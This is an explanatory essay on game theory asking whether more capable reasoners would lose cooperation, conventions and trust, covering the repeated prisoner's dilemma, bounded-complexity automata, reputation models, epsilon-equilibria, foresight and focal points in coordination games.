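# Will more capable reasoners lose the norms, conventions and trust that cognitive limits support?

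## What are norms, conventions and trust, and what would a better reasoner do differently?

Norms, conventions and trust let people deal with one another without having to write and enforce a contract each time. Economists and philosophers study them with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Most game theory assumes that players calculate perfectly, but in some theorems players cooperate only because their abilities are limited. Those theorems don't settle what would happen to social order if people or machines became much better at strategic reasoning.

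The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players know in advance that they will play exactly a hundred rounds, they defect in all of them in every equilibrium, yet people in laboratory experiments cooperate to some extent. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* addresses this discrepancy by keeping the assumption that players maximise their payoffs and adding a cap on how complicated their strategies may be, an approach that goes back to *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). Cooperation then becomes possible in equilibrium, even when the cap is very large.

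That result applies to one kind of game, in which both players know in advance which round is last and care only about their own payoffs. Whether something similar holds for driving on the right or lending a neighbour a ladder depends on what kind of game each one is and on what the better reasoner is better at.

### Convention, norm and trust

Everyone in the United States drives on the right. Driving on the left would work just as well, but each driver keeps right because the others do, and would soon crash if they alone switched. The philosopher David Lewis based his 1969 analysis of convention on cases like this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his full definition. A regularity of behaviour in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone has roughly the same preferences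 about the possible combinations of actions. Each person must also prefer that everyone conform, provided all but one already do. Finally, there must be an alternative regularity, incompatible with the actual one, that people would prefer everyone to follow if nearly everyone already did.

Lewis adds that all this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* contrasts this with mutual knowledge, using a class in which each student knows that the instructor will be late but may have no idea what the others know. Tyler Burge objected that Lewis's account is too intellectual, because people in an isolated society might believe that theirs is the only possible language and still be following a convention when they spoke it. If Lewis is right, having a convention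 already takes a good deal of reasoning about other minds, so a better reasoner should find the definition easier to meet.

Following a norm often means doing something you would rather not. Someone cutting a cake would like the biggest slice, but takes an equal one because the others expect it. In Bicchieri's *The Rules We Live By* (2006), the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, a rule counts as a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies to a type of situation and conditionally prefer to follow it. They prefer to follow it only if they believe both that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to, and are perhaps ready to punish those who don't.

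On this definition, a norm can exist even where hardly anyone acts on it. Bicchieri cites a study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help. They knew that the norm of reciprocity would oblige them to return the favour.

A driver who breaks a convention alone loses by it. In an example of Robert Sugden's, by contrast, two academics swap houses for a sabbatical, and each saves trouble by leaving the other's house in a mess, though both would rather have two clean houses than two dirty ones. The drivers are in a coordination game, where each player wants to match the others, while the academics are in a social dilemma, where each gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate. The two kinds of rule overlap in practice. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because people reproach whoever breaks them.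 Margaret Gilbert replied that this tendency does not make the "ought" part of what a convention is.

Trust means making oneself vulnerable to another person while expecting that person not to exploit it, as when a householder pays a builder before the work starts. Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe turned this into a laboratory game in 1995. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* describes two anonymous players who start with $10 each. The first decides how much to pass to the second, the experimenter triples that amount, and the second decides how much to send back. They play once, and nobody, including the experimenters, can tell who did what, so reputation and punishment cannot affect their choices. If both players care only about money and know this about each other, the second will keep everything, so the first will send nothing.

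In fact 30 of the 32 first players sent something, $5.16 on average, and five sent all $10. First players lost about 50 cents on average. Of the 28 second players whose partners had sent more than a dollar, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more than their partner had sent. The game has since become a standard measure of trust. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount sent changes with details such as whether the partner is real or simulated. People can also send money as a gift, so the game is an imperfect measure of trust.

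### Two payoff tables

The payoffs below show exactly how the two kinds of game differ. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first, then the column player's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's best reply is the action with the highest payoff, given what that player expects the others to do. Against a cooperator, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. Against a defector, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defection is the best reply either way, so a player who wants only these payoffs should defect, however well they understand the other player's mind. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others. This game has only one, mutual defection, which gives each player 1.

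| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The stag hunt comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a deer only if all keep to their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) uses these same payoffs and argues that the game is a better model of the social contract than the prisoner's dilemma. Both players hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. If the other player hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag yields 4*p* on average and hunting hare always yields 3, so stag is the better choice only when *p* is above 3/4.

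A player who has no idea what the other will do, and so puts *p* at one half, expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare. Hare is therefore the risk-dominant choice, meaning the best one when the other player is equally likely to choose either action. Rational players can still reach the better equilibrium, but in Skyrms's words "they need a measure of trust to do so".

The public goods game is the many-player version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player decides how much of a sum of money to put into a common pool, which the experimenter multiplies and splits equally among all the players. In *Tolerance to ambiguous uncertainty predicts prosocial behavior*, each player has $8 and the experimenter doubles the pool. Under these rules, a dollar contributed in a group of four would return only 50 cents to the contributor, although the group as a whole would gain a dollar.

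### Reasoning about other reasoners

The prediction that the first player in the trust game sends nothing comes from backward induction, which means working out the last move and then reasoning back to the start. The second player moves last and would keep any money sent, so the first player foresees this and keeps the $10. The first player needs to know only that the second is rational and selfish. In a longer game, such as a hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects in the first round by this reasoning must be confident about what the other will conclude about what the player will conclude, and so on, through roughly as many layers as there are rounds left.

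Theorists cover all the layers at once by assuming common knowledge of rationality, which means that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that in games of perfect information, where players move in turn and see every earlier move, this assumption implies the backward-induction outcome.

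The argument is shortest in the centipede game, where two players, Ann and Bob, take turns choosing to stop or pass. Passing increases the sums at stake, but a player who passes just before the other stops loses a little. If Ann stops at once, she gets 2 and Bob gets 1; if Bob stops at the next move, he gets 4 and Ann gets 1; if Ann stops at the move after that, she gets 4 and Bob gets 3. Aumann (1998), *On the Centipede Game*, considers the last move that play could reach under common knowledge of rationality. Suppose it is Ann's second. Then Bob knew one move earlier that she would stop there, so he would have stopped first to get 4 instead of 3, and play would not have reached her second move. The same reasoning rules out every other move after the first, so Ann stops immediately.

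Binmore has long disputed that rational players must keep using backward induction after someone has departed from it. If Ann passes, she has done what the theory rules out, so Bob has some reason to doubt that the theory describes her correctly. Aumann's centipede proof avoids this dispute because it assumes rationality only at moves that play reaches. Common knowledge of rationality is still a very strong assumption, and a player can be very clever without satisfying it, because it depends on what everyone in the group knows about each other.

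Level-*k* reasoning is a more modest model, with a finite number of layers. A level-0 player follows some simple rule, a level-1 player best-replies to level 0, a level-2 player best-replies to level 1, and so on. If level 0 tosses a coin in the stag hunt, level 1 hunts hare, since hare yields 3 and stag yields 2 on average. Level 2 expects hare and hunts hare too, as does every level above. If level 0 instead hunts stag four times in five, stag is worth 3.2 to level 1, which is more than 3, and all higher levels hunt stag. In both cases, the choice depends on the guess about level 0, and reasoning beyond level 1 doesn't change it.

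Added levels of reasoning made no difference in the stag hunt, but they reduce cooperation in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a level-0 player cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for good. A level-1 player cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, earning 5 instead of 3 because the other player can no longer retaliate. A level-2 player expects this and defects from the ninth round. Each further level defects one round earlier, so two level-3 players cooperate for seven rounds and two level-10 players never cooperate.

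### What "more capable" can mean

Herbert Simon, the economist who named bounded rationality, described rationality as bounded when it falls short of omniscience in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978). He said it falls short mostly because people don't know all the alternatives, are uncertain about outside events, or can't calculate consequences. Simon developed the idea in response to a picture of a decision-maker who knows every available option, can compute what follows from each, and can rank the results on one consistent scale.

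The idea began in Milwaukee in the 1930s, where two agencies ran the city's playgrounds together. Their heads seemed to agree on the aims but fought constantly over how to divide money between maintenance and supervised play. According to the textbook, they should have balanced the marginal returns, but nobody could measure those returns. According to Simon, people in that position search until they find an option that meets some standard of "good enough", which he called satisficing.

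Simon went on to describe large organisations as "machinery for coping with the limits of man's abilities to comprehend and compute", and later gave a similar explanation for some of people's willingness to follow social rules. If institutions exist partly to compensate for these limits, more capable reasoners might not need them. But an agent can outgrow the limits in several different ways, and can do so in one way without the others.

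**Depth of strategic thought** is the number of steps of "I think that you think" reasoning a player can take, the *k* in level-*k*. As the arithmetic above shows, greater depth can erode cooperation in a social dilemma but make no difference in a coordination game.

**Foresight** is how far into the future a player looks, and contrary to the usual worry, more of it can support cooperation. Hobbes discussed a "Foole" who sees no reason to keep a promise when breaking it pays, and in Skyrms's reading the Foole's mistake is to ignore the future. Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma there is a 60 per cent chance of another, so that play lasts two and a half rounds on average. Two players who cooperate until betrayed, and then defect for good, expect 7.5 each. Someone who always defects against such a player gets 5 once and then 1 in each later round, for an expected total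 of 6.5. Cooperation is therefore a best reply to conditional cooperation. Defection is still the best reply to a constant defector, since it earns 2.5 and conditional cooperation earns 1.5. Looking ahead has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which the players still need trust. A player who considered only the current round would defect whatever he expected the other to do.

**Memory and computation** limit how complicated a strategy a player can carry out. Neyman measures this with automata, simple machines that have a fixed number of internal states. Each machine chooses an action based on its current state and changes state based on what the other player does. Constant defection needs one state, and cooperating until betrayed needs two. Cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the hundredth needs a hundred, because the machine has to count the rounds. Having more memory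 than the opponent doesn't always help much. Elchanan Ben-Porath proved that in games of pure conflict, such as matching pennies, the player with the bigger machine gains almost nothing in the long run unless that machine is exponentially bigger than the opponent's.

**An accurate model of the other player** means knowing that player's options, motives and likely behaviour, and a player can be poor at this while excelling at everything else. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Kreps and colleagues, 1982) showed that doubts about any of these can explain cooperation even when the number of rounds is fixed. An agent that knew all of them would lose those doubts and might stop cooperating as a result. In the stag hunt, an accurate model might help cooperation, since a hunter who can recognise a reliable partner can hunt stag without much risk.

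### Ability is not preference

None of these abilities determines what an agent wants. In game theory, a rational agent chooses the best reply according to its own preferences, which need not be selfish. Bicchieri illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma played once for money and four people who rank its outcomes differently. In the table, C stands for cooperate and D for defect, and a player's own move is listed first.

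| Player | Ranking, best to worst | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | DC, CC, DD, CD | defects | defects |
| Benevolent | CC, DD, CD, DC | cooperates | defects |
| Altruistic, with a selfish partner | CD, CC, DD, DC | cooperates | cooperates |
| Norm-following | CC, DD, DC, CD | cooperates | defects |

All four could reason flawlessly. The altruist cooperates no matter what the other player does. For the norm-follower, the norm has turned the social dilemma into a coordination game, in which the best choice depends on what the other player will do. More memory or deeper foresight would help the norm-follower predict the other player more accurately, but it would not change the wish to cooperate with cooperators.

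This makes experiments hard to interpret. When quick thinkers or powerful language models defect more often than others, they may have seen further into the game or may just care less about the other player, and we can't tell which from the choice alone. The second player's choice in the trust game comes close to separating these explanations, because that player moves last, with the money already in hand, and has no later moves to predict. Keeping all or nearly all of the money, as twelve second players did in 1995, took no more skill than sending back more than the partner had risked, as another twelve did.

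## Why does foresight undo cooperation when the end is known, and how do cognitive limits restore it?

Two players who know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times, with the payoffs given earlier, could earn 30 points each by cooperating throughout. If they reason by backward induction, they earn only 10 each. Round ten has no later rounds for their choices to affect, so both defect, as they would in a single game. Both can foresee this in round nine. Cooperating then would not change what happens in round ten, so they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to round one.

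A shorter proof shows that no one cooperates in any Nash equilibrium. If someone did, there would be a last round in which a player cooperates. That player could instead defect from that round on, which would gain at least one point immediately. The player would lose nothing later, because they were getting only 1 in each later round and a constant defector never gets less than that. Since the player would do better by switching, the original strategies could not have been an equilibrium.

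The centipede game, which Rosenthal introduced in 1981, unravels in the same way, but the players take turns. Here is Ann and Bob's game from the previous section with one more move.

| | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Bob stops at move 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody stops | 6 | 5 |

At move 4 Bob prefers 6 to 5, so he stops. Ann foresees this at move 3 and stops, because she prefers 4 to 3. Bob then stops at move 2 to get 4 instead of 3, so Ann stops at move 1 and takes 2, although both would have done much better by passing every time. Passing requires trust, because at move 1 Ann risks one point for the chance of gaining two. She should pass if she thinks Bob will pass with a probability above one third. Cooperation therefore unravels only if she is fairly sure that Bob reasons backwards, which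 is why experimenters have tried the game on chess players.

The argument therefore requires more than clever players. Both must know which round is last, know that the other knows it, and so on, for about as many layers as there are rounds. Each must care only about their own total and be just as sure that the other does too. Each must be able to carry out any plan, including one that treats round nine differently from round ten, and must take every available gain, however small. The short proof doesn't mention layers of knowledge, but it assumes that each player already has correct expectations about the other.

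Real players often cooperate even when they know which round is the last. *Three steps ahead* (Heller, 2015) describes ten-round experiments by Selten and Stoecker in which pairs usually cooperated for the first six rounds and began to defect only in the last four. Once one player defected, both almost always defected for the rest of the game. A theory of how people play has to explain both the early cooperation and the later defection.

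### Players who cannot count to the last round

In Neyman's explanation, players can use only strategies that an automaton from the previous section could carry out with a fixed number of states. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one in which the automaton cooperates and one in which it defects. The automaton starts by cooperating, then in each later round enters the state that matches the other player's previous move.

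A machine with fewer states than there are rounds cannot cooperate until the last round and then defect. Consider a nine-state machine in the ten-round game, facing a partner who cooperates until betrayed and then defects for good. To defect only in round ten, the machine would need a defecting state for that round. That leaves at most eight states for the first nine rounds, so it would have to visit one of them twice. Because the partner has cooperated in every round, whatever followed the first visit to that state also follows the second. The machine therefore keeps repeating the same cooperating states and never reaches the defecting one.

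This is enough to make cooperation an equilibrium. Against a partner who cooperates until betrayed, a first defection in round ten gains 2 points, but no machine with nine states or fewer can carry it out. A first defection in round nine gains nothing, and any earlier one loses points. Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that backward induction fails here because it relies on intermediate strategies that neither player can carry out.

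Whether tit-for-tat is an equilibrium between machines with limited states depends more on the exact payoffs than short accounts suggest. The University of Illinois lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity* state that it is one whenever the machines have at least two states and fewer states than rounds. This holds if a lone defector gets 4 points, as in Aaronson's version of the game. But if a lone defector gets 5, a five-state machine that repeats four cooperations and one defection earns 31 points against tit-for-tat in ten rounds, one more than tit-for-tat earns against itself. Five states are too few to count ten rounds, but the machine's second cycle ends in round ten, so it defects when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate.

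Neyman's 1985 theorem also covers machines with far more states than there are rounds. For any whole number *k*, if the number of rounds *T* is large enough and both machines have between *T*^(1/*k*) and *T*^*k* states, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/*k* of full cooperation. With *k* = 3 and a thousand rounds, the range is from ten states to a billion, if a thousand rounds is enough for the theorem to apply.

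A machine with a billion states could easily count to a thousand, so the equilibrium has to use those states for something else. The Illinois slides outline how Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis did this in 1994. Each player opens with a random string of moves, called a "business card" in the slides, and the players then even out any difference in score. After that they alternate between long stretches of cooperation and short tests, in which each plays back a combination of both cards. Any mistake leads to permanent defection. A machine needs separate states for each card it might have to remember, and with long enough cards it has none to spare for counting the rounds.

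If the machines grow large enough, cooperation disappears. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, gives Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's thresholds for a game of *n* rounds in which mutual cooperation pays 3:

- If both machines have at least 2^(*n*−1) states, the only equilibrium is defection in every round.
- If at least one machine has fewer than 2^(*cn*) states, where *c* = ε/(12(1+ε)), then long enough games have an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 3 − ε per round.

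For an average above 2.9, *c* is about 0.0076, so the permitted number of states doubles roughly every 132 extra rounds. Only one of the two players needs to be limited. *Finitely repeated games with finite automata* (Neyman, 1998) proves a similar result for two-player games in general, with a bound on one machine that grows more slowly than any exponential function of the number of rounds.

Cooperation must collapse at 512 states in a ten-round game and at 2^99 states, or about 6 × 10^29, in a hundred-round game. A device with *b* bits of memory has 2^*b* possible states, so 2^99 states require only 99 bits, just enough to record whether the other player cooperated in each of the first 99 rounds. A person with a pencil and a sheet of paper can store more than that. Measuring complexity by the length of the shortest program that carries out a strategy gives a similar result. According to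 *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, Lacote showed in 2005 that cooperation survives in finitely repeated games only if one player's program is substantially shorter than the number of rounds.

These theorems therefore can't explain much cooperation among agents that take notes, at least in games of ordinary length, and such agents have little of this cooperation left to lose by becoming more capable. The theorems also don't set a fixed level of ability at which cooperation ends, because a memory of any size is small enough to support cooperation if the game is long enough.

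Even where they apply, the theorems show only that cooperation is possible. In the long run, the equilibrium payoffs in Neyman's model range from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, as they do in an endless game. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that this kind of cooperation depends on using up the machine's capacity with a complicated pattern of play, which would collapse with any noise. It is hard to imagine people exchanging random codes so that neither has the capacity to cheat.

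Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, makes the same complaint about complexity and suggests deducting points for memory use instead of capping memory. Suppose each round's points are worth 95 per cent of the previous round's. Betraying a tit-for-tat player in round 100 then gains 2 points that are worth about 0.012 at the start. If the deduction for counting rounds is larger than that, both players do better to stick to tit-for-tat. Any deduction above zero is enough if the game is long enough. If only one player is exempt from the deduction, that player defects in the last round and the other still doesn't count, so they lose a single round of cooperation.

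This is a more believable account of why people don't plan a betrayal months ahead, and it suggests that people cooperate less when remembering takes little effort. But when remembering takes effort for both players, it predicts cooperation up to the last round, while Selten and Stoecker's players usually stopped cooperating earlier.

### Doubt about the other player

In the 1982 model of Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, both players, Row and Column, can count the rounds. Column is rational and selfish, and thinks there is a small probability *q* that Row can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise, Row is rational and selfish too.

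Suppose Row is in fact selfish. If Row defects after Column has cooperated, Column knows that Row isn't a tit-for-tat player, and by ordinary backward induction both players defect for the rest of the game. Row gets at most 5 in that round and 1 in every round after it. Row therefore loses a lot by defecting early, provided that Column would otherwise have kept cooperating.

Column has good reason to cooperate. With *n* rounds left, Column can cooperate until Row defects and then defect for good. If Row is a tit-for-tat player, this plan earns 2*n* points more than mutual defection. If Row is selfish, Column loses at most one point, by scoring 0 instead of 1 in a single round. With a hundred rounds left and a one-in-ten chance *q* that Row is a tit-for-tat player, the plan earns at least 19 points more than mutual defection on average. A selfish Row who imitates tit-for-tat earns almost as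 much as Column, because neither player can get far ahead in tit-for-tat play.

*Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* turns this into a bound. With the payoffs used here, a selfish Row is certain to play tit-for-tat as long as more than 6/*q* + 2 rounds remain. That is 62 rounds if *q* is one in ten and 602 if it is one in a hundred, however long the whole game is. Column defects in some early rounds in some equilibria, but in the equilibria that are better for the players, both cooperate until at most 63 rounds remain when *q* is one in ten. A thousand-round game then has at least 937 rounds of cooperation, and may well have more, because the bound is loose. In one example, Column is certain that Row plays tit-for-tat and would defect only in the last round, but the bound allows for ten rounds of defection.

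Column's cooperation is trust in the sense used here, because it leaves Column open to a betrayal that Column doesn't expect yet. Kreps and colleagues call the probability *q* Row's reputation, and Row cooperates as long as that reputation is worth more than a single betrayal. Most of the trustworthy behaviour in the model can come from people who intend to cheat at the end. They have a reason to cooperate until then only because a few others might be sincere. If it were common knowledge from the start that Row was selfish, there would be no cooperation.

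Surprisingly little doubt is enough to sustain cooperation. Kreps and colleagues consider a case in which Row is selfish and Column knows it, but Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving Column, and Column pretends to be deceived because Column does better that way. They then consider a case in which Row knows that Column knows, but Column isn't sure of this, and the two still cooperate until near the end. Cooperation therefore unravels only if the players know each other's character, know that they both know it, and so on.

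The tit-for-tat player is slightly odd because it has a fixed habit instead of preferences about each round. Kreps and colleagues also consider a more natural kind of doubt, in which each player thinks the other might enjoy cooperating with a cooperator, as Bicchieri's norm-follower from the previous section does. There is then an equilibrium with cooperation until the last few rounds, but there are also equilibria without it, so each player has to expect the other to cooperate. Each must also be unsure of the other's tastes. If it is common knowledge that Row is selfish, doubt about Column's tastes can't sustain cooperation.

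Evolutionary models offer some evidence on where sincere reciprocators would come from. *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Nachbar, 1989) simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Robert Axelrod's simulations had favoured cooperation, but Nachbar traced this to a restricted list of strategies that had removed defection as an equilibrium. With the equilibria of the finite game restored, exploiters eventually wiped out cooperation, though partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first. Guttman's *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* adds rational players to an evolutionary model and derives the uncertainty that the 1982 model assumed. So the number of sincere reciprocators may depend on how many players can adjust their behaviour as they go.

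In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model directly in the laboratory and found that it predicted behavior well. It also accounts for the late betrayals that the memory-based explanations do not cover.

This explanation matters most for predicting what better reasoners would do, because its players already reason perfectly. Column can't find out whether Row is sincere by thinking longer. Column might find out by reading Row's intentions or inspecting Row's source code, if either were possible, but Row has a strong incentive to make that evidence misleading.

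### Settling for nearly the best

Roy Radner (1980), in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, relaxed the assumption that players take every gain. In his model, firms choose how much to produce each year in an industry that will last for a known time. They could earn more by jointly holding back output, but backward induction rules this out, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. If each firm instead accepts a strategy that earns almost as much as its best reply, collusion can last for much of the industry's life.

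In the prisoner's dilemma, this requires very little slack. If both players cooperate until betrayed, the most a player can gain by deviating is 2 points in total, by defecting in the last round. That averages 0.2 points a round over ten rounds and 0.02 over a hundred, the latter being less than one per cent of the payoff from cooperating. A player who ignores differences of that size has no reason to start the unravelling.

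In the last round, however, the player must choose between 3 points and 5, and 2 points is no longer a small fraction of what is at stake. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, distinguish Radner's test, which judges a strategy from the start of the game, from a stricter one that judges each action when a player could deviate. Under the stricter test, a player who tolerates a loss of less than one point will defect in the last round, since defecting there gains at least one point whatever the other player does. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, so cooperation unravels again.

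Radner's result therefore describes players who adopt a plan and don't reconsider it, which sounds like Simon's satisficing. A faster reasoner might reconsider if the only obstacle is that checking is a nuisance, but someone who doesn't care about gaining a fraction of a per cent would behave the same way at any level of intelligence.

### Why it can pay to see only one step ahead

Heller asks why people don't learn to see all the way to the end of the game if seeing further ahead is an advantage. The other models leave this question open. In his model, the length of the game is random, with a high chance of another round after each one. Players differ in how early they find out that the end is coming. A one-step player learns it when one round remains, and a three-step player when three remain. Before the game, each player has a probability *p* of finding out how far ahead the other can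 see.

He uses slightly different payoffs. In one case, mutual cooperation pays 5, mutual defection pays 1, a lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Until they learn when the game will end, all players cooperate unless someone defects. Players who see one step ahead defect only in the last round. Players who see three steps ahead defect in the last two rounds, or in the last three if they know that the other player also sees three steps ahead.

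Players act differently only in the third-to-last and second-to-last rounds, so only those rounds affect who does better. If *p* is one half and foresight carries no penalty, the average payoffs over these two rounds are as follows.

| | Against a one-step player | Against a three-step player |
|---|---|---|
| **One-step player** | 10 | 5 |
| **Two-step player** | 11 | 3.5 |
| **Three-step player** | 11 | 4 |

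Against a one-step opponent, players who look three steps ahead do better than those who look one step ahead, because they defect in the second-last round while the opponent still cooperates. Against a three-step opponent, one-step players do better. Two three-step players often betray each other in the third-last round, but a three-step player who recognises a one-step opponent doesn't fear such an early betrayal and so cooperates for one more round.

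Each type therefore does better when it is rare. When the population is split evenly between the two types, both average 7.5 and neither can spread at the other's expense. Two-step players average only 7.25, because they can't defect early but opponents who recognise them do.

Seeing four or more steps ahead doesn't help either. A player who defects with four rounds left gains 1 point immediately but gives up the chance to betray an unsuspecting opponent in the next round. When *p* is one half, that chance is worth 2.5 points on average. If *p* rises above 0.8, the opponent has usually noticed the player's foresight already, so waiting is no longer worthwhile and players compete to defect ever earlier. If *p* falls below about 0.31, too few opponents notice a one-step player for short foresight to be an advantage. In either case, Heller finds no stable population that cooperates in the early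 rounds. Between these two values, when the reward for cooperation is high enough, the mixture of one-step and three-step players is essentially the only stable population that does so, although a population of constant defectors is also stable.

The result holds even if unlimited foresight takes no effort, so short-sighted players can persist even when everyone could look further ahead. But it depends on honest signals. If players can effortlessly fake any level of foresight, everyone defects in every round, because a far-sighted player can pass as a short-sighted one and defect first. Heller also sketches a version in which deception and detection both take effort. In that version, three-step players try to pass as one-step players, and the mixture can survive as long as they are sometimes detected.

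### When the last round is slightly uncertain

Heller's players cooperate early on because they don't yet know when the game will end. The same was true in the previous section's game, which had a 60 per cent chance of another round. The folk theorem shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium in a wide range of games without a known end, where even perfect reasoners have no last round from which to start the induction.

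Even slight uncertainty about the game's length may be enough to restore cooperation. Neyman returned to the problem in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* with players who have no limits on memory or calculation. They always know the number of rounds to within one, and nearly always know it exactly. Each also knows that the other knows it, and so on for many layers. There are about ten layers if the game has about a thousand rounds and the chance that the players don't know its exact length is one in a hundred. Because the layers eventually stop, an equilibrium close to full cooperation exists.

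Neyman's players fall just short of common knowledge of when their game will end, and people in ordinary dealings rarely have it either. Two firms may know that their contract runs out in December without being certain that it won't be renewed, or that the other firm is certain of this. A public announcement that both firms would stop trading on a fixed date might settle the matter, but thinking harder about the contract wouldn't.

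## Can reasoning alone tell players which convention to follow?

In the Hi-Lo game, two players choose High or Low at the same time, without talking. Each gets 10 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where good reasoners defect because each can gain by it, neither player can gain by cheating. Game theory still has trouble explaining why they would choose High.

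| Hi-Lo | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) reports that virtually everyone in experiments chooses High. But Low is the best reply to Low, just as High is the best reply to High, so both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria. Ann has a reason to choose High only if she expects Bob to choose it, and the same is true for Bob. She can work out that he is in this position, and he can work out that she has done so, but at each step the choice still depends on what the other is expected to do. Common knowledge of rationality doesn't settle the choice, because if each were sure that the other would choose Low, both would rationally choose Low and both would be right about the other.

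High is Ann's best reply as long as she thinks Bob will choose it with a probability above 1/11. But a perfect best-replier starts with no belief about Bob, and more best-reply reasoning can't provide one, because it only turns beliefs about the other player into choices.

Ann might assume that Bob is equally likely to choose High or Low, which makes High worth 5 on average and Low worth 0.5. Gold and Colman call this a fallacy. If the argument were sound, Bob would follow it too and choose High for certain, so Ann would have been wrong to give him even odds. Correcting the odds only makes High more attractive, so the mistake doesn't change her choice here, but she had no grounds for assuming even odds.

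Or she might reason that Bob is much like her and will probably choose whatever she does. Most decision theorists reject this, because her choice doesn't cause his. The same reasoning would lead her to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Caring about Bob doesn't help either. The two always get the same payoff, so an altruistic Ann ranks the outcomes the same way a selfish one does.

### Making the better outcome a rule of reason

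John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten dealt with the problem in 1988 by adding a payoff-dominance principle to the definition of rationality, under which rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for all of them whenever there is one. This gives the right answer in Hi-Lo, but it assumes that rational players choose the better equilibrium without explaining why. Harsanyi and Selten themselves regarded the principle as a temporary workaround.

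Harsanyi later gave up the principle because of an argument by Aumann about the stag hunt. In Aumann's version, two stag hunters get 9 each and a lone stag hunter gets 0. A hare hunter gets 8 if the other hunts stag but only 7 if both hunt hares, since they may chase the same one. A hunter who plans to hunt hare would still promise to hunt stag, because he gets 8 instead of 7 if the other believes him and hunts stag. So neither hunter learns anything about the other's plans from such a promise, and hunting stag is the better choice only if the other hunts stag with a probability above 7/8.

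Aumann's argument doesn't apply to Hi-Lo, because a player who meant to choose Low would want the other to choose Low as well, and so would have no reason to announce High. A single word beforehand would settle the game if the players shared a language, which Lewis regarded as a convention too.

Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater suggest that players who can't talk choose what they would have agreed on if they could, a theory they call virtual bargaining. Gold and Colman object that people have no reason to keep an agreement they never made. That seems right about obligation, but virtual bargaining could still correctly describe how people arrive at High.

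### What stands out, and what happened last time

Payoff dominance can't settle which convention to follow when the options are equally good, as with driving on the left or the right, because any argument from the payoffs for keeping right applies equally to keeping left. *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions* (2017) examines which games players can solve by "purely rational principles" when every outcome is a shared win or a shared loss. Some are easy because one option wins whatever the other player does. But if two players must pick the same one of two equally good options, and nothing else distinguishes the options, they can only guess and will succeed half the time.

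People usually have more than reasoning to guide them. Thomas Schelling asked his students when and where they would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Many chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station, according to the American Economic Association. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he called such a solution a focal point. Any other place would have worked as well if both had gone there.

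Someone meeting a stranger could choose Grand Central with very little thought, because it was the first place that came to mind, or with more, because it would probably come to the stranger's mind. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes both methods from a third, choosing what would be obvious to people trying to solve a coordination problem, such as the Eiffel Tower for a meeting in Paris. The first method works only if people happen to think alike. The third takes deliberate thought about the problem the two people share. The economist Richard Zeckhauser, recalling Schelling's course, said it taught that "if you reflect hard, and place yourself in another's shoes", you can work out where to meet.

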